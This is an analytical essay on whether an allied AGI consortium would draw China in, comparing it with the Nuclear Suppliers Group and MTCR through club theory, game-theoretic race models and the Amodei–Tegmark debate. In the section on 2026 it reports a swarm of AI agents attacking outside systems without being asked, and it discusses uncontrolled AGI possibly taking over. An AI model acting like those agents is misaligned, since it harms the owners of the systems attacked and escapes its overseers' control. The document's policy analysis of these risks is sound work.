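# Would an Allied AGI Consortium Draw China In? Export-Restraint Regimes and Capability-Pooling Clubs Compared

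## What supplier regimes and AGI consortia are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. An AGI consortium is a proposed project in which several governments would develop AGI together. If the United States and its partners founded one, China would be the most important state left outside, and the founders would have to judge how it would respond.

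In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members set conditions on nuclear exports, and applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members restrict exports of missiles and missile technology. So a powerful outsider can come to want to join a club that others founded. But the members of those two groups restrict certain exports, while the members of an AGI consortium would build a capability and keep it from everyone else. The question is whether that difference removes an outsider's reason to join, and whether the consortium's founders could design the project to restore one.

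Anyone planning a joint AGI project needs to judge before it starts whether China would ask to join or build its own system. Governments that expect a request to join can start small, keep the technology among members and settle the terms of entry later. If they expect a rival system instead, they have to plan for a faster race from the day they announce the project. Any offer meant to prevent that race should be in the founding rules, because votes, ownership shares and the location of the computers are hard to renegotiate once members have invested.

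### How a supplier regime works

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on lists of sensitive goods and on conditions for selling them. Exporters form such groups because a state that refuses a sale alone achieves little if the buyer can go to another supplier. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses British archives to trace one case. In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which are electrical devices with ordinary industrial uses. A few inverters run at the high frequencies that uranium centrifuges need. The nuclear suppliers held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991, so in 1978 Britain used its own export law and asked other governments individually to do the same. Pakistan had working centrifuges by that year. Britain approached five countries that it believed made inverters and six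 more that might. It did not approach a longer list of countries, including China, that could have made them if they wished.

The regimes replace this kind of improvisation with a routine. Members agree on a control list of goods and on conditions that buyers must meet. Each government then writes both into its own law and decides on its own export licences. Members tell one another when they refuse a licence, and a second member consults the first before it sells the same item. Decisions need consensus, so one objection blocks a change to the rules or the entry of a new member. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty, formal secretariat or general budget, and it takes no collective decisions on licences. France insisted on this looseness in the 1970s because it did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Cold War committee in which each Western ally could veto the others' exports to the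 Soviet bloc. Members of the MTCR also describe their regime as an informal political understanding that creates no legal obligations. Members do not make anything together in either regime.

The NSG grew out of India's nuclear test of May 1974, which relied on technology that Canada and the United States had supplied. The United States invited Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union to talks, and the group dates its creation to 1975. The Soviet Union was the main adversary of the United States, but the State Department wanted the principal suppliers included from the start. The group aims to keep peaceful nuclear trade from contributing to weapons programmes. One list covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and a second, added in 1992, covers industrial goods with nuclear uses. Members accept limits on the terms under which they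 sell these items. They may sell items on the first list to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state opens all its nuclear activities to international inspection, promises peaceful use, and agrees not to pass the goods on without consent. Members keep their own reactors and any nuclear weapons they have. Stewart reports that one of Britain's aims in 1975 was for the guidelines to leave its status as a nuclear-weapon state untouched. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that the group now has 48 participating governments and that a newcomer must accept all the guidelines.

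The G7 countries announced the MTCR, which now has 35 partners, in April 1987 after talks that had begun in 1983. Their aim was to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 1992 the partners widened it to chemical and biological weapons. The strictest rules apply to rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, cites an American negotiator's explanation that 500 kilograms is the mass of a fairly crude nuclear warhead and 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where anyone might use one. Partners commit themselves to a strong presumption against exporting such systems and an absolute ban on exporting the factories that make them, and they review exports of less sensitive parts case by case. For most partners, then, membership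 means lost sales, but some had to give up more. Spector notes that the United States in several cases backed an applicant only if it scrapped its own missiles above the threshold, and that South Africa had to end satellite-launcher programmes as well. India entered in 2016 without any such demand.

The NSG's members approved China's entry at their plenary in May 2004, according to Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*. China applied to the MTCR the same year, but *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (Arms Control Today, 2004) reports that members meeting in Seoul that October could not reach the consensus needed to admit it. They have not admitted it since. NTI's profile *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, which NTI stopped updating in April 2026, lists the application as under review. In a November 2025 white paper carried by China Daily, the Chinese government claims participation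 in the NSG but only "contacts" with the MTCR.

### What an AGI consortium would be

An AGI consortium would have to settle several matters that no supplier regime covers, including funding and training. Governments would pool money for chips, data centres, electricity and staff. A single programme would train frontier AI models, meaning those at or near the most capable level of the day, either in its own laboratory or through companies under contract.

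Custody is harder because a finished model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model. The members would have to decide where the weights are stored, who guards them, and whether each government keeps a copy or sends requests to a machine in another country. They would also need rules on who may use the model, for what purposes, and what non-members receive. Those rules could create two tiers, in which full members share both the capability and the decisions about it, while second-tier states get limited benefits in return for restricting their own activities.

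The idea of an AGI consortium has so far come from researchers. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers from the research organisation Forethought, proposes an American-led project modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Partner governments would have a real say over a small number of decisions, and the United States would run the rest. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress that it does not plan to take further.

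No AGI consortium exists, and no government appears to have formally proposed one by early October 2026. That autumn's official initiatives have other aims. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of the most advanced AI models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission back it. They want mandatory testing and possibly an oversight institution within the United Nations framework. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Two weeks later the United States and 16 other countries, including Japan, Germany and South Korea, endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, widen researchers' access to advanced computing,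 and find new ways of funding science (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). This is closer to pooling because it concerns shared use of computers, but its aims do not include building a model together. Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, and WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China promotes, are not joint development projects either.

### Two kinds of club

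Economists call something a club good when members can share it without using it up and can still exclude non-members, as with a toll road with light traffic. A public good differs in that nobody can be excluded. For example, if fewer states have nuclear missiles, the whole world is safer, including states that did nothing to help.

A supplier regime produces both public goods and benefits reserved for members. Brockmann, Bromley and Héau (2022), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describe the MTCR's published guidelines and control list as public goods that any state may adopt on its own. The partners keep for themselves a vote on the rules and on new applicants, intelligence about smuggling networks, good practice in enforcement, and the standing that comes with belonging to an exclusive group. They have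 declared that membership entitles nobody to another partner's technology. But Brockmann and colleagues observe that supplier states take membership into account when they decide on export licences, so a state that joins could reasonably hope for easier trade.

An AGI consortium would produce mainly a club good, though not a pure one. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so one member's use of the model for medicine or tax administration leaves the others no worse off, as long as there is enough computing power for all of them. A military or commercial lead, however, shrinks with every state that shares it. Scholars of international relations use the term "relative gains" for what a state gains compared with a rival, rather than in absolute terms. The more the members value the consortium for its relative gains, the less it resembles a pure club good.

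| | Supplier regime (NSG, MTCR) | AGI consortium |
|---|---|---|
| What members give | Some sales, and the freedom to sell on their own terms | Money, chips and staff; under most proposals, any frontier training of their own |
| What members get | A vote on the rules, shared intelligence, standing, some weight in licensing | Use of the model and a say over its uses |
| What an outsider can do to the club | Sell what the members refuse to sell | Build its own system, steal the weights, withhold inputs |
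| What a new member does to the old ones | Closes a leak, but adds a veto | Adds resources, but thins out the lead |

Supplier regimes and AGI consortia differ most in the position of outsiders. An exporter outside a supplier regime can undo the members' restraint by filling the orders they turn down, and this has been a problem for the MTCR throughout its existence. Of the 13 states that exported newly made complete missiles with a range above 280 kilometres between 1987 and 2021, Brockmann and colleagues count eight as MTCR partners. China, Iran and North Korea are among the suppliers outside the regime. Members therefore have a lasting reason to want such a state to join, which gives it bargaining power. An outsider doesn't have that power over a consortium. A Chinese model, however good, would not make the consortium's model less useful for designing drugs. It would erode the consortium's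 lead, but members could respond to that by speeding up their own work as easily as by admitting China.

Admitting a new member to a supplier regime has drawbacks for existing members too, which the usual contrast between open and closed clubs tends to hide. Partners share intelligence, some of it highly classified, and every new member gains a veto. Brockmann and colleagues report that since Bulgaria joined the MTCR in 2004, Russia has refused to approve applicants from the European Union or NATO, including at least nine EU states. But joining did not give Russia its partners' missiles, whereas a rival admitted to an AGI consortium as a full member would acquire the technology the consortium was formed to build.

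Real clubs can mix the two types. Forethought notes that proposals for an international project to manage the risks of advanced AI generally require all frontier development to take place inside the project. Members would accept restraint as well as pooling, and a state with its own strong programme would have to close it or hand it over. That is a heavier demand than any in the NSG guidelines, under which nuclear-armed members keep their arsenals.

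### Wanting in, accepting the terms, getting in

Whether China would join a consortium depends on three questions, and the founders need to answer each. The first is whether China wants to enter, which depends on how membership compares with its outside option, meaning what it can achieve alone or with other partners. The second is whether it would accept the terms offered. A government may want the model and still object to foreign inspectors, little voting power, or weights stored in another country. The third is whether the members would admit China. They might prefer to keep their lead, or doubt that China would keep its promises.

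China's record shows that the answers can differ. It wanted to enter the NSG, accepted the guidelines and won the members' consent within a few months in 2004. It also applied to the MTCR and agreed to follow its guidelines, but was not admitted because some partners, including the United States, did not trust its enforcement of export controls. An argument that a consortium's success would make China eager to join is therefore relevant only to the first question. Evidence that Washington would refuse China a seat would not show whether China would have asked for one.

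## The case that pooling capability leaves a rival no reason to join

A sceptic can argue that an allied AGI consortium would have none of the pull that supplier regimes have had on China. The main duty of members of a restraint regime is to forgo something, such as certain sales. An exporter outside the regime can fill the orders that members turn down, so they want it inside and will offer it a vote and some standing to join. Members of a capability-pooling club combine money, talent and equipment to build a capability and decide who else may use it. That capability is worth more to them the further outsiders lag, so admitting a rival destroys part of its value. They offer the rival nothing, or a junior place that it values less than its own programme. The rival then builds its own system, and the founders end up in a race.

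The claims about exporters and the members' reluctance are well supported, but the conclusion that a rival would have no reason to join is too strong.

### Why exporters want every supplier inside

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the spread of nuclear weapons through the dealings between suppliers, buyers and the great powers that try to stop dangerous sales. Without a supplier cartel, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder for market share. Gheorghe argues that buyers can then play suppliers off against one another, and some acquire nuclear weapons or the means to build them later. She uses this account to explain why the world has nine nuclear-armed states rather than the 25 or more that some analysts predicted.

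If nine of the ten countries that make a part for a weapons programme refuse to sell it, the buyer can still get it from the tenth, at a higher price and after a longer wait. The nine lose sales and only delay the programme. If the tenth also refuses, the buyer has to learn to make the part itself, which may take years. The nine therefore have a strong reason to want the tenth to join, and it can ask for something in return. Giving it a vote, a seat at the meetings and a better chance of export licences harms the members much less than its sales to the buyer did. Whether such offers drew China in has to be judged from the record of its accession.

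Exporters compete on conditions as well as on price. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, an older article on the same market, describes exporters who undercut one another's safeguards and political conditions. A buyer can then choose the seller with the loosest requirements. This is why members of a supplier regime care so much about common conditions, and why one large exporter with looser ones does so much damage.

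Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that powerful states also accept regimes of this kind, such as the NSG and the MTCR, because they reinforce those states' privileged technological position. Joining is also fairly safe because cheating does limited harm. A tenth nuclear-armed country, for example, would upset the military balance much less than the first did. The paper contrasts these regimes with an international monopoly, a single body that would control the most advanced form of a technology. Powerful states tend to fear a monopoly because a rival might cheat on it or capture it. An allied AGI consortium differs from a supplier regime in much the same way, except that the paper's monopoly would ideally benefit all nations, whereas the consortium would start by leaving some out.

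The undercutting argument has limits even for exporters. Gheorghe expects suppliers to find cooperation harder if great-power competition intensifies in a multipolar world, so the rivalry that would keep China out of an AGI consortium also strains supplier regimes. A restraint regime can also provoke other countries to develop the technology themselves. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel* warns that a cartel of nuclear exporters would carry some risk of this, although it would make independent development more expensive.

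### What a new member costs a club

The economist James Buchanan worked out in 1965 how large a club should be. He wanted to account for the goods between purely private ones, which are best used by one person or family, and purely public ones. Most goods fall in this range. Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023), an introduction to his thought, quotes his remark that few goods, if any, meet "the conditions of extreme collectiveness". One of his examples was swimming pools, which people share in poorer communities and families own privately in richer ones.

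In his theory, each new member lowers the share of the cost that existing members pay but adds to the crowding. The club should grow until the saving from one more member no longer covers the extra crowding. For example, if a pool costs 12,000 a year to run, and each additional family makes it worse for every other family by an amount worth 30 a year, the club should stop at 20 families. Going from 19 families to 20 cuts each family's bill from about 632 to 600, a saving of 32, which is more than the 30 lost to crowding. Going from 20 to 21 would save each family only about 29.

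This simple version treats members as interchangeable, since any family crowds the pool as much as any other. In a consortium of states, who joins matters far more than how many members there are. Developing AGI would be very expensive, so each contributor would save the others money, and sharing the finished model would cost little. On those grounds the consortium should be large, and China, with its money and engineers, should be one of the most welcome applicants. But admitting China would also end the members' lead over it, and that lead may be why several of them paid in. Admitting Portugal or New Zealand would not have that effect. Club theory therefore predicts a large consortium that leaves out the main rival.

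In supplier regimes, by contrast, admitting an important exporter adds another veto but does not in itself take away what the members joined for.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

In 1988 the American political scientist Joseph Grieco gave the worry about relative gains its standard form. He argued that a state judges a deal by its own gain and by the gap between that gain and its partner's. He wrote the state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k, which is always above zero, measures how much the gap troubles the state. If a deal gives a state 2 and its partner 3, a state with a k of 1 gets a utility of 2 − 1 = 1 and signs. With a k of 3, its utility is 2 − 3 = −1, and it refuses even though the deal would have made it better off in absolute terms. Grieco expected k to be high between states that might one day fight, because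 no world government can stop a stronger partner from using its strength.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the worry fades as the number of states grows. In a world of two states, a deal that leaves a state 1 behind its partner changes its relative position in no other way. In a world of eleven, a state that signs the same deal falls 1 behind its partner but moves 2 ahead of each of the nine states outside it. Robert Powell argued the same year that the worry depends on the cost of war. A state has reason to fear its partner's larger gain if the partner could use it to attack or to make believable threats. If war would be so costly that neither side would fight, the gap matters less and the two can cooperate.

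These replies are weaker for an allied AGI consortium than for most other cases. The consortium would combine the efforts of the United States, Japan, European countries and perhaps others, leaving two serious competitors where there had been several. Snidal's reply fails when there are only two competitors, so pooling would itself make relative gains matter more.

Powell's condition is harder to judge. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence, because it would allow neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence. In his view, even a state with massive economic and conventional advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, the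 United States and China are in something like the situation in which Powell expected cooperation to be possible. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Leaders who expect AGI to make their rival's nuclear forces useless will value a lead enormously. A lead would also bring some advantages without war, such as new markets and more weight in negotiations.

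### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how the incentives combine. Each figure is a side's gain or loss if the rival joins, compared with zero if it stays outside.

| The rival enters | Members | Rival | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restraint regime | +5 | −2 + 3 + 1 = +2 | Nobody |
| A pool, as a full member | 2 − 6 = −4 | 2 + 6 = +8 | The members |
| A pool, in the second tier | A gain, because the rival's programme ends | 3 − 7 = −4 | The rival |

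When the rival joins the restraint regime, the members gain 5 because a leak closes. The rival gives up sales worth 2, expects 3 from easier trade and gains 1 in standing. Both sides gain, so the rival applies and the members accept.

If the rival becomes a full member of the pool, each side gains 2 from working together, but a lead worth 6 passes from the members to the rival. The members end up 4 worse off, so they refuse to admit it, although the rival would gain 8. If the rival instead joins a second tier, it gets access to the model, worth 3, but must close its own programme, worth 7. The members would offer those terms, but the rival would end up 4 worse off and so turns them down.

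Under Grieco's formula, a government that cares enough about relative gains would stay out of even a restraint regime such as the NSG. The rival gains 2 and the members gain 5, so joining is worth 2 − 3k to the rival, which is negative when k, its sensitivity to relative gains, is above two thirds. In practice, the members' 5 is spread over dozens of governments and consists mostly of a lower risk that other countries get nuclear weapons. Nobody can use that against the new member, so there is little reason for k to be high. Applying the formula to the pool in the same way would count the lead of 6 twice, because that lead is already a relative gain.

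The members' payoff from granting the rival full membership is 2 minus the value of the lead, so they would admit it if the lead were worth less than 2. The sceptic's argument is therefore much weaker if AGI arrives gradually, with several countries reaching each stage within months of one another, than if the first country gets a decisive advantage.

The two payoffs also add up to +4, so a bargain is possible in principle. The rival could pay the members 5 for a full seat, leaving them 1 better off and itself 3 better off. But its promise to pay would be hard to believe, because once it had the model it could stop paying and would be tempted to. Paying in advance avoids this commitment problem, but the payment would have to be something the members value as much as their lead. Emery‑Xu and colleagues, writing about agreed caps on AI development, doubt that a country with a significant lead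 could be offered enough in return for accepting one. They add that leaders can cling to an advantage despite evidence that it will not last. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had argued convincingly that it soon would.

For the second tier, the rival's choice depends on whether its own programme is worth more to it than access to someone else's model. History suggests that great powers value their own programmes very highly. Emery‑Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control agreements since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers agreed to limit the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but they already had nuclear weapons, which served the same purpose better, and the Soviet Union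 broke the convention anyway. The United States left the treaty limiting ballistic missile defences once such defences began to look workable. Smaller states have often given up weapons programmes, but they could rely on a major power to protect them. China has no such protector, and it would hardly accept the consortium's founders in that role.

A second-tier offer differs from those treaties in that it would give the member the use of a powerful model in return for its restraint. Such an offer has no close precedent between great powers. The main argument that pooling would draw a rival in rests on the hope that the consortium would pull far ahead, which would also make the rival's own programme less valuable.

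### Pooling makes a rival want a full seat more

In the example, the rival gains 2 from joining the restraint regime and 8 from joining the pool as a full member. Pooling therefore makes the rival more eager for a full seat, but the members are no longer willing to offer one, and the rival is no longer willing to settle for less.

Economists who study coalitions have reached a similar result by looking at what happens to outsiders when a coalition grows. As Eyckmans and Finus (2009) summarise the pattern, outsiders who benefit from a coalition have a reason to stay out and enjoy the benefit for free, so stable coalitions tend to be small. For example, firms outside a cartel profit when its members cut output. Where a coalition harms outsiders, they have a reason to cooperate, and stable coalitions tend to be large.

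A supplier regime resembles the output cartel, since any sale its members refuse goes to someone else. On this theory exporters are better off outside, so members have to offer them something to join. An AGI consortium harms its rivals, so the theory implies that a rival would want to join, contrary to the sceptic's conclusion. But large coalitions form only if outsiders can enter. If any state could join the consortium by paying a fee, it might well grow until it included China. If the existing members vote on each applicant, it stops growing once the next applicant would harm them more than it helps them.

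A rival that expects to learn most of what it needs within a year without joining has less reason to join. Knowledge about AI spreads through published papers, staff who change jobs, and theft. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, a theoretical study of firms that do research together, finds that a coalition of the whole industry is rarely stable when outsiders can benefit from its findings, because some firms prefer to benefit without contributing. The same spread of knowledge would also shorten the members' lead, though, so they would lose less by letting the rival in.

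The founders could therefore infer little from a Chinese application, since China could sensibly respond to the announcement by asking for a full seat and speeding up its own programme in the same month. China might also refuse second-tier membership only because the offer was worth less than what it had at home, so a refusal would not show that it rejected joint development as such.

### RAND's model of the race

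In the last step of the sceptic's argument, the rival builds its own system, which makes the contest a race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out a simple mathematical model of such a race in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report. Two identical countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into managing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, which represents the benefits of adopting AGI once someone else has built it.

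If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, because a rushed AGI could escape control, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or set off a conflict. The following table gives one country's expected payoff, in general and then for the invented values A = 10, B = 4, x = 0.25 and c = 1.

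| Own pace | Other country's pace | Expected payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 7 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7.5 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 4.5 |

If the other country accelerates, a country always does better to accelerate too, because the shared cost c will arrive either way and slowing down only lowers its chance of coming first. If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected prize but brings on the shared cost c, so the outcome depends on which is larger.

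When (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. In the example, the extra prize is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so both accelerate and get 6 each instead of the 7 they would have got at a shared baseline. When c is larger, the countries face a coordination game. It is stable for both to stay at the baseline or for both to accelerate, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Raising c to 2 in the example has this effect, because a country that accelerates alone would then get 6.5 instead of 7.5.

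Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries then collect returns from ordinary AI progress. Each gets C if both hold to the baseline, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, a shared baseline is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

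The left side is the temptation to race for AGI itself, weighted by how soon it might come. With the numbers from the first example, the second bracket is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. For restraint to last, C has to exceed F by about 0.06 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in a given round, and by 2 if the chance is 80 percent. So restraint becomes harder as AGI seems closer, which is also when governments would be most likely to found a consortium.

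This condition may be hard to satisfy, because a country that sprints alone will often earn more in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a strategy in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI seems far enough away, restraint then lasts as long as C is greater than D, each country's return when both accelerate. This second condition is easier to believe, since racing at full speed hurts both countries. But the threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing, so Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

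The model makes many simplifications, most of which the paper lists. The countries are identical and have the same information and beliefs about the risks. AGI is certain to arrive, there is no advantage in coming second, and the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The most important gap for the question of a consortium is that a country can only choose its pace, and cannot join the other or admit it. The model also cannot describe a consortium that starts with a lead, because two countries that move at the same pace always have equal chances.

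The model supports part of the sceptic's case. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate as well, so an allied project that looks like a sprint would give China a strong reason to do the same. In the model, a consortium could also change China's incentives without admitting anyone. Convincing China that whoever came second would be shut out would lower B, widen the gap between A and B, and increase the temptation to race. If the members instead convinced China that it would get generous access, B would rise. With B at 7 in the example, the extra prize from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the cost of 1, so a shared baseline becomes stable. Both countries accelerating would also remain stable, so a believable promise of access would make restraint possible but not certain.

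### Who expects an allied project to provoke a rival

The claim that an allied project would provoke a rival programme has more support than the claim that it would provoke a rival bloc. Abraham and colleagues model two countries and leave races with more participants to future work, so their result does not show whether third countries would side with China. Emery‑Xu and colleagues consider what would happen if major actors such as the United States and the European Union pooled their resources. They think the group might get so far ahead that even other great powers could not hope to catch up, and that this might deter others from trying. They also say that the great powers might not accept the arrangement, depending on how easily the technology spreads and how dangerous rogue actors are.

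Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues considers a more violent reaction, an attack on a rival's AGI programme, and how a country might prevent one. He likens China's leaders, if they faced a decisive loss in the race, to Japan's leaders in 1941, whose desperation led them into a disastrous war. He thinks that racing hard makes it more difficult to reassure a rival. But he also notes that a multinational group without China might reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to restrain the United States. This is an objection to the sceptical view that an allied project is just a bigger American one. It holds only if the allies have real power over the project, because Beijing would have no reason to see them as a restraint if they had only a small say.

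Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, do compare their proposal with the NSG. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on standards to keep military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow those standards to get advanced military AI, much as buyers of nuclear technology have to accept the safeguards the NSG requires. The cartel would therefore have two tiers, but it would be much closer to a supplier regime than to a consortium that builds AGI, because its leading members would be rivals who set rules together and each keep their own programmes.

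Vaynman and Volpe argue that even their cartel would fail if being first to AGI gave a state a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries, or if anyone could keep a secret lead for long. In 2025 they expected neither to be the case, partly because Chinese firms such as DeepSeek had kept producing competitive models despite American chip export controls. A government that expects a massive first-mover advantage will see the most value in an allied consortium. But if that government is right, the cartel would fail too, and the consortium's founders could not fall back on it to bring China under common rules.

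## The case that an allied lead can bring a rival in

Supporters of an allied AI project can accept that a rival will refuse a junior place while its own programme looks more valuable, but they argue that a large enough lead would reverse the comparison. In the invented figures used earlier, the rival turned down the second tier because access to the members' model was worth 3 and its own programme was worth 7. If a long lead raised the value of access to 6 and cut the value of the rival's programme to 2, the rival would gain 4 by joining. On this view, exclusion gives the rival a reason to come to terms, so the founders should build the lead first and make the offer afterwards.

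### The entente strategy

The best-known statement of this view is the "entente" strategy that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, set out in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the central passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to argue against it.

In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies seeks a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It uses AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. Meanwhile it offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. As countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they are better off if they "give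 up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits" and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

The members of such a coalition could leave AI development to companies and cooperate on chips, export controls and defence. Building one AI system together, through an AGI consortium, would be another way to gain the lead, and the rival would get the same offer of second-tier membership in return for closing its own programme.

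Amodei calls the offer "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. The analogy fits third countries better than the rival, since the Soviet Union kept its arsenal and started giving nuclear aid of its own. Sharing did not always secure restraint either, as India's 1974 nuclear test showed. Amodei hopes that his strategy could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. But the Soviet Union did not give up its weapons to join a Western club, and Russia still has them.

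Amodei's coalition would also demand more of China than any supplier regime would. The Nuclear Suppliers Group never asked the Soviet Union to change its system of government. Amodei's coalition would ask China to support efforts to promote democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party would probably see as a threat to its rule. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei raises the possibility that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. He presents this as a stronger version of his position and does not make it a condition of any bargain, but Chinese leaders could still conclude that no terms on offer would leave them in power.

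Others who want to lead first would ask less of China. China Books Review's *Before parity* recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation". It assumes that China will catch up, so it treats the American lead as a short period in which to shape norms. China could keep its programme under that approach, which would make a deal easier to reach but would not end the race.

### Tegmark's criticism

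Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, objects above all to the phrase "scaling quickly". He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety to win. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a suicide race because he expects developers to build AGI before they know how to control it. An AGI that escaped control would harm the country that built it as much as its rival. If he is right, the coalition would have neither a stick nor a carrot, because it would not control the system that was supposed to provide them.

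As Tegmark notes, Amodei and others who favour the entente agree that an AI smarter than people could take over. They disagree with Tegmark about whether careful developers can prevent a takeover in time.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Each country would set national safety standards, like those for medicines and aircraft, because this serves its own interest. Companies could sell any tool that met the standards, but AGI would have to wait until its developers could give quantitative guarantees of safety. The United States and China could then harmonise their standards and together press other countries to adopt them.

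This is much closer to a supplier regime than to a pool. China would join as a co-author of the rules, and neither side would need a lead. But it depends on both governments believing that they could not control an AGI. If either thought it could, it would see the other's pause as a chance to get ahead. Tegmark also does not explain how each side would check on the other.

### Amodei's position in 2026

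Two years later Amodei had moved towards Tegmark's position on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

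He proposed three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
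3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The offer to China came with conditions. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei argued a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He backed limits on sales of chips and chip-making equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's). NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he restated the third step as coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

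In both the 2024 and 2026 essays, democracies stay ahead, deny China chips and approach it from a position of strength. In 2024 the coalition would scale quickly and China would eventually give up competing, whereas in 2026 everyone would slow down and China would keep its programme. China's reason to agree also changes, from avoiding exclusion to avoiding a danger that both countries share. The 2026 plan is closer to arms control, and Falcucci notes in a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that Amodei mentions the Cold War talks on limiting strategic weapons.

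Slowing down while staying far ahead is difficult unless China slows too. Suppose China is 12 months behind and both sides advance at the same speed. If the democracies slow to three quarters of that speed and China does not, the gap shrinks by three months a year and disappears after four years. In 2024 Amodei relied on the democracies' speed to maintain the lead. If they slow down, chip controls have to maintain it instead by holding China back. He also has a commercial interest in those controls, because slowing Chinese developers protects Anthropic from competitors.

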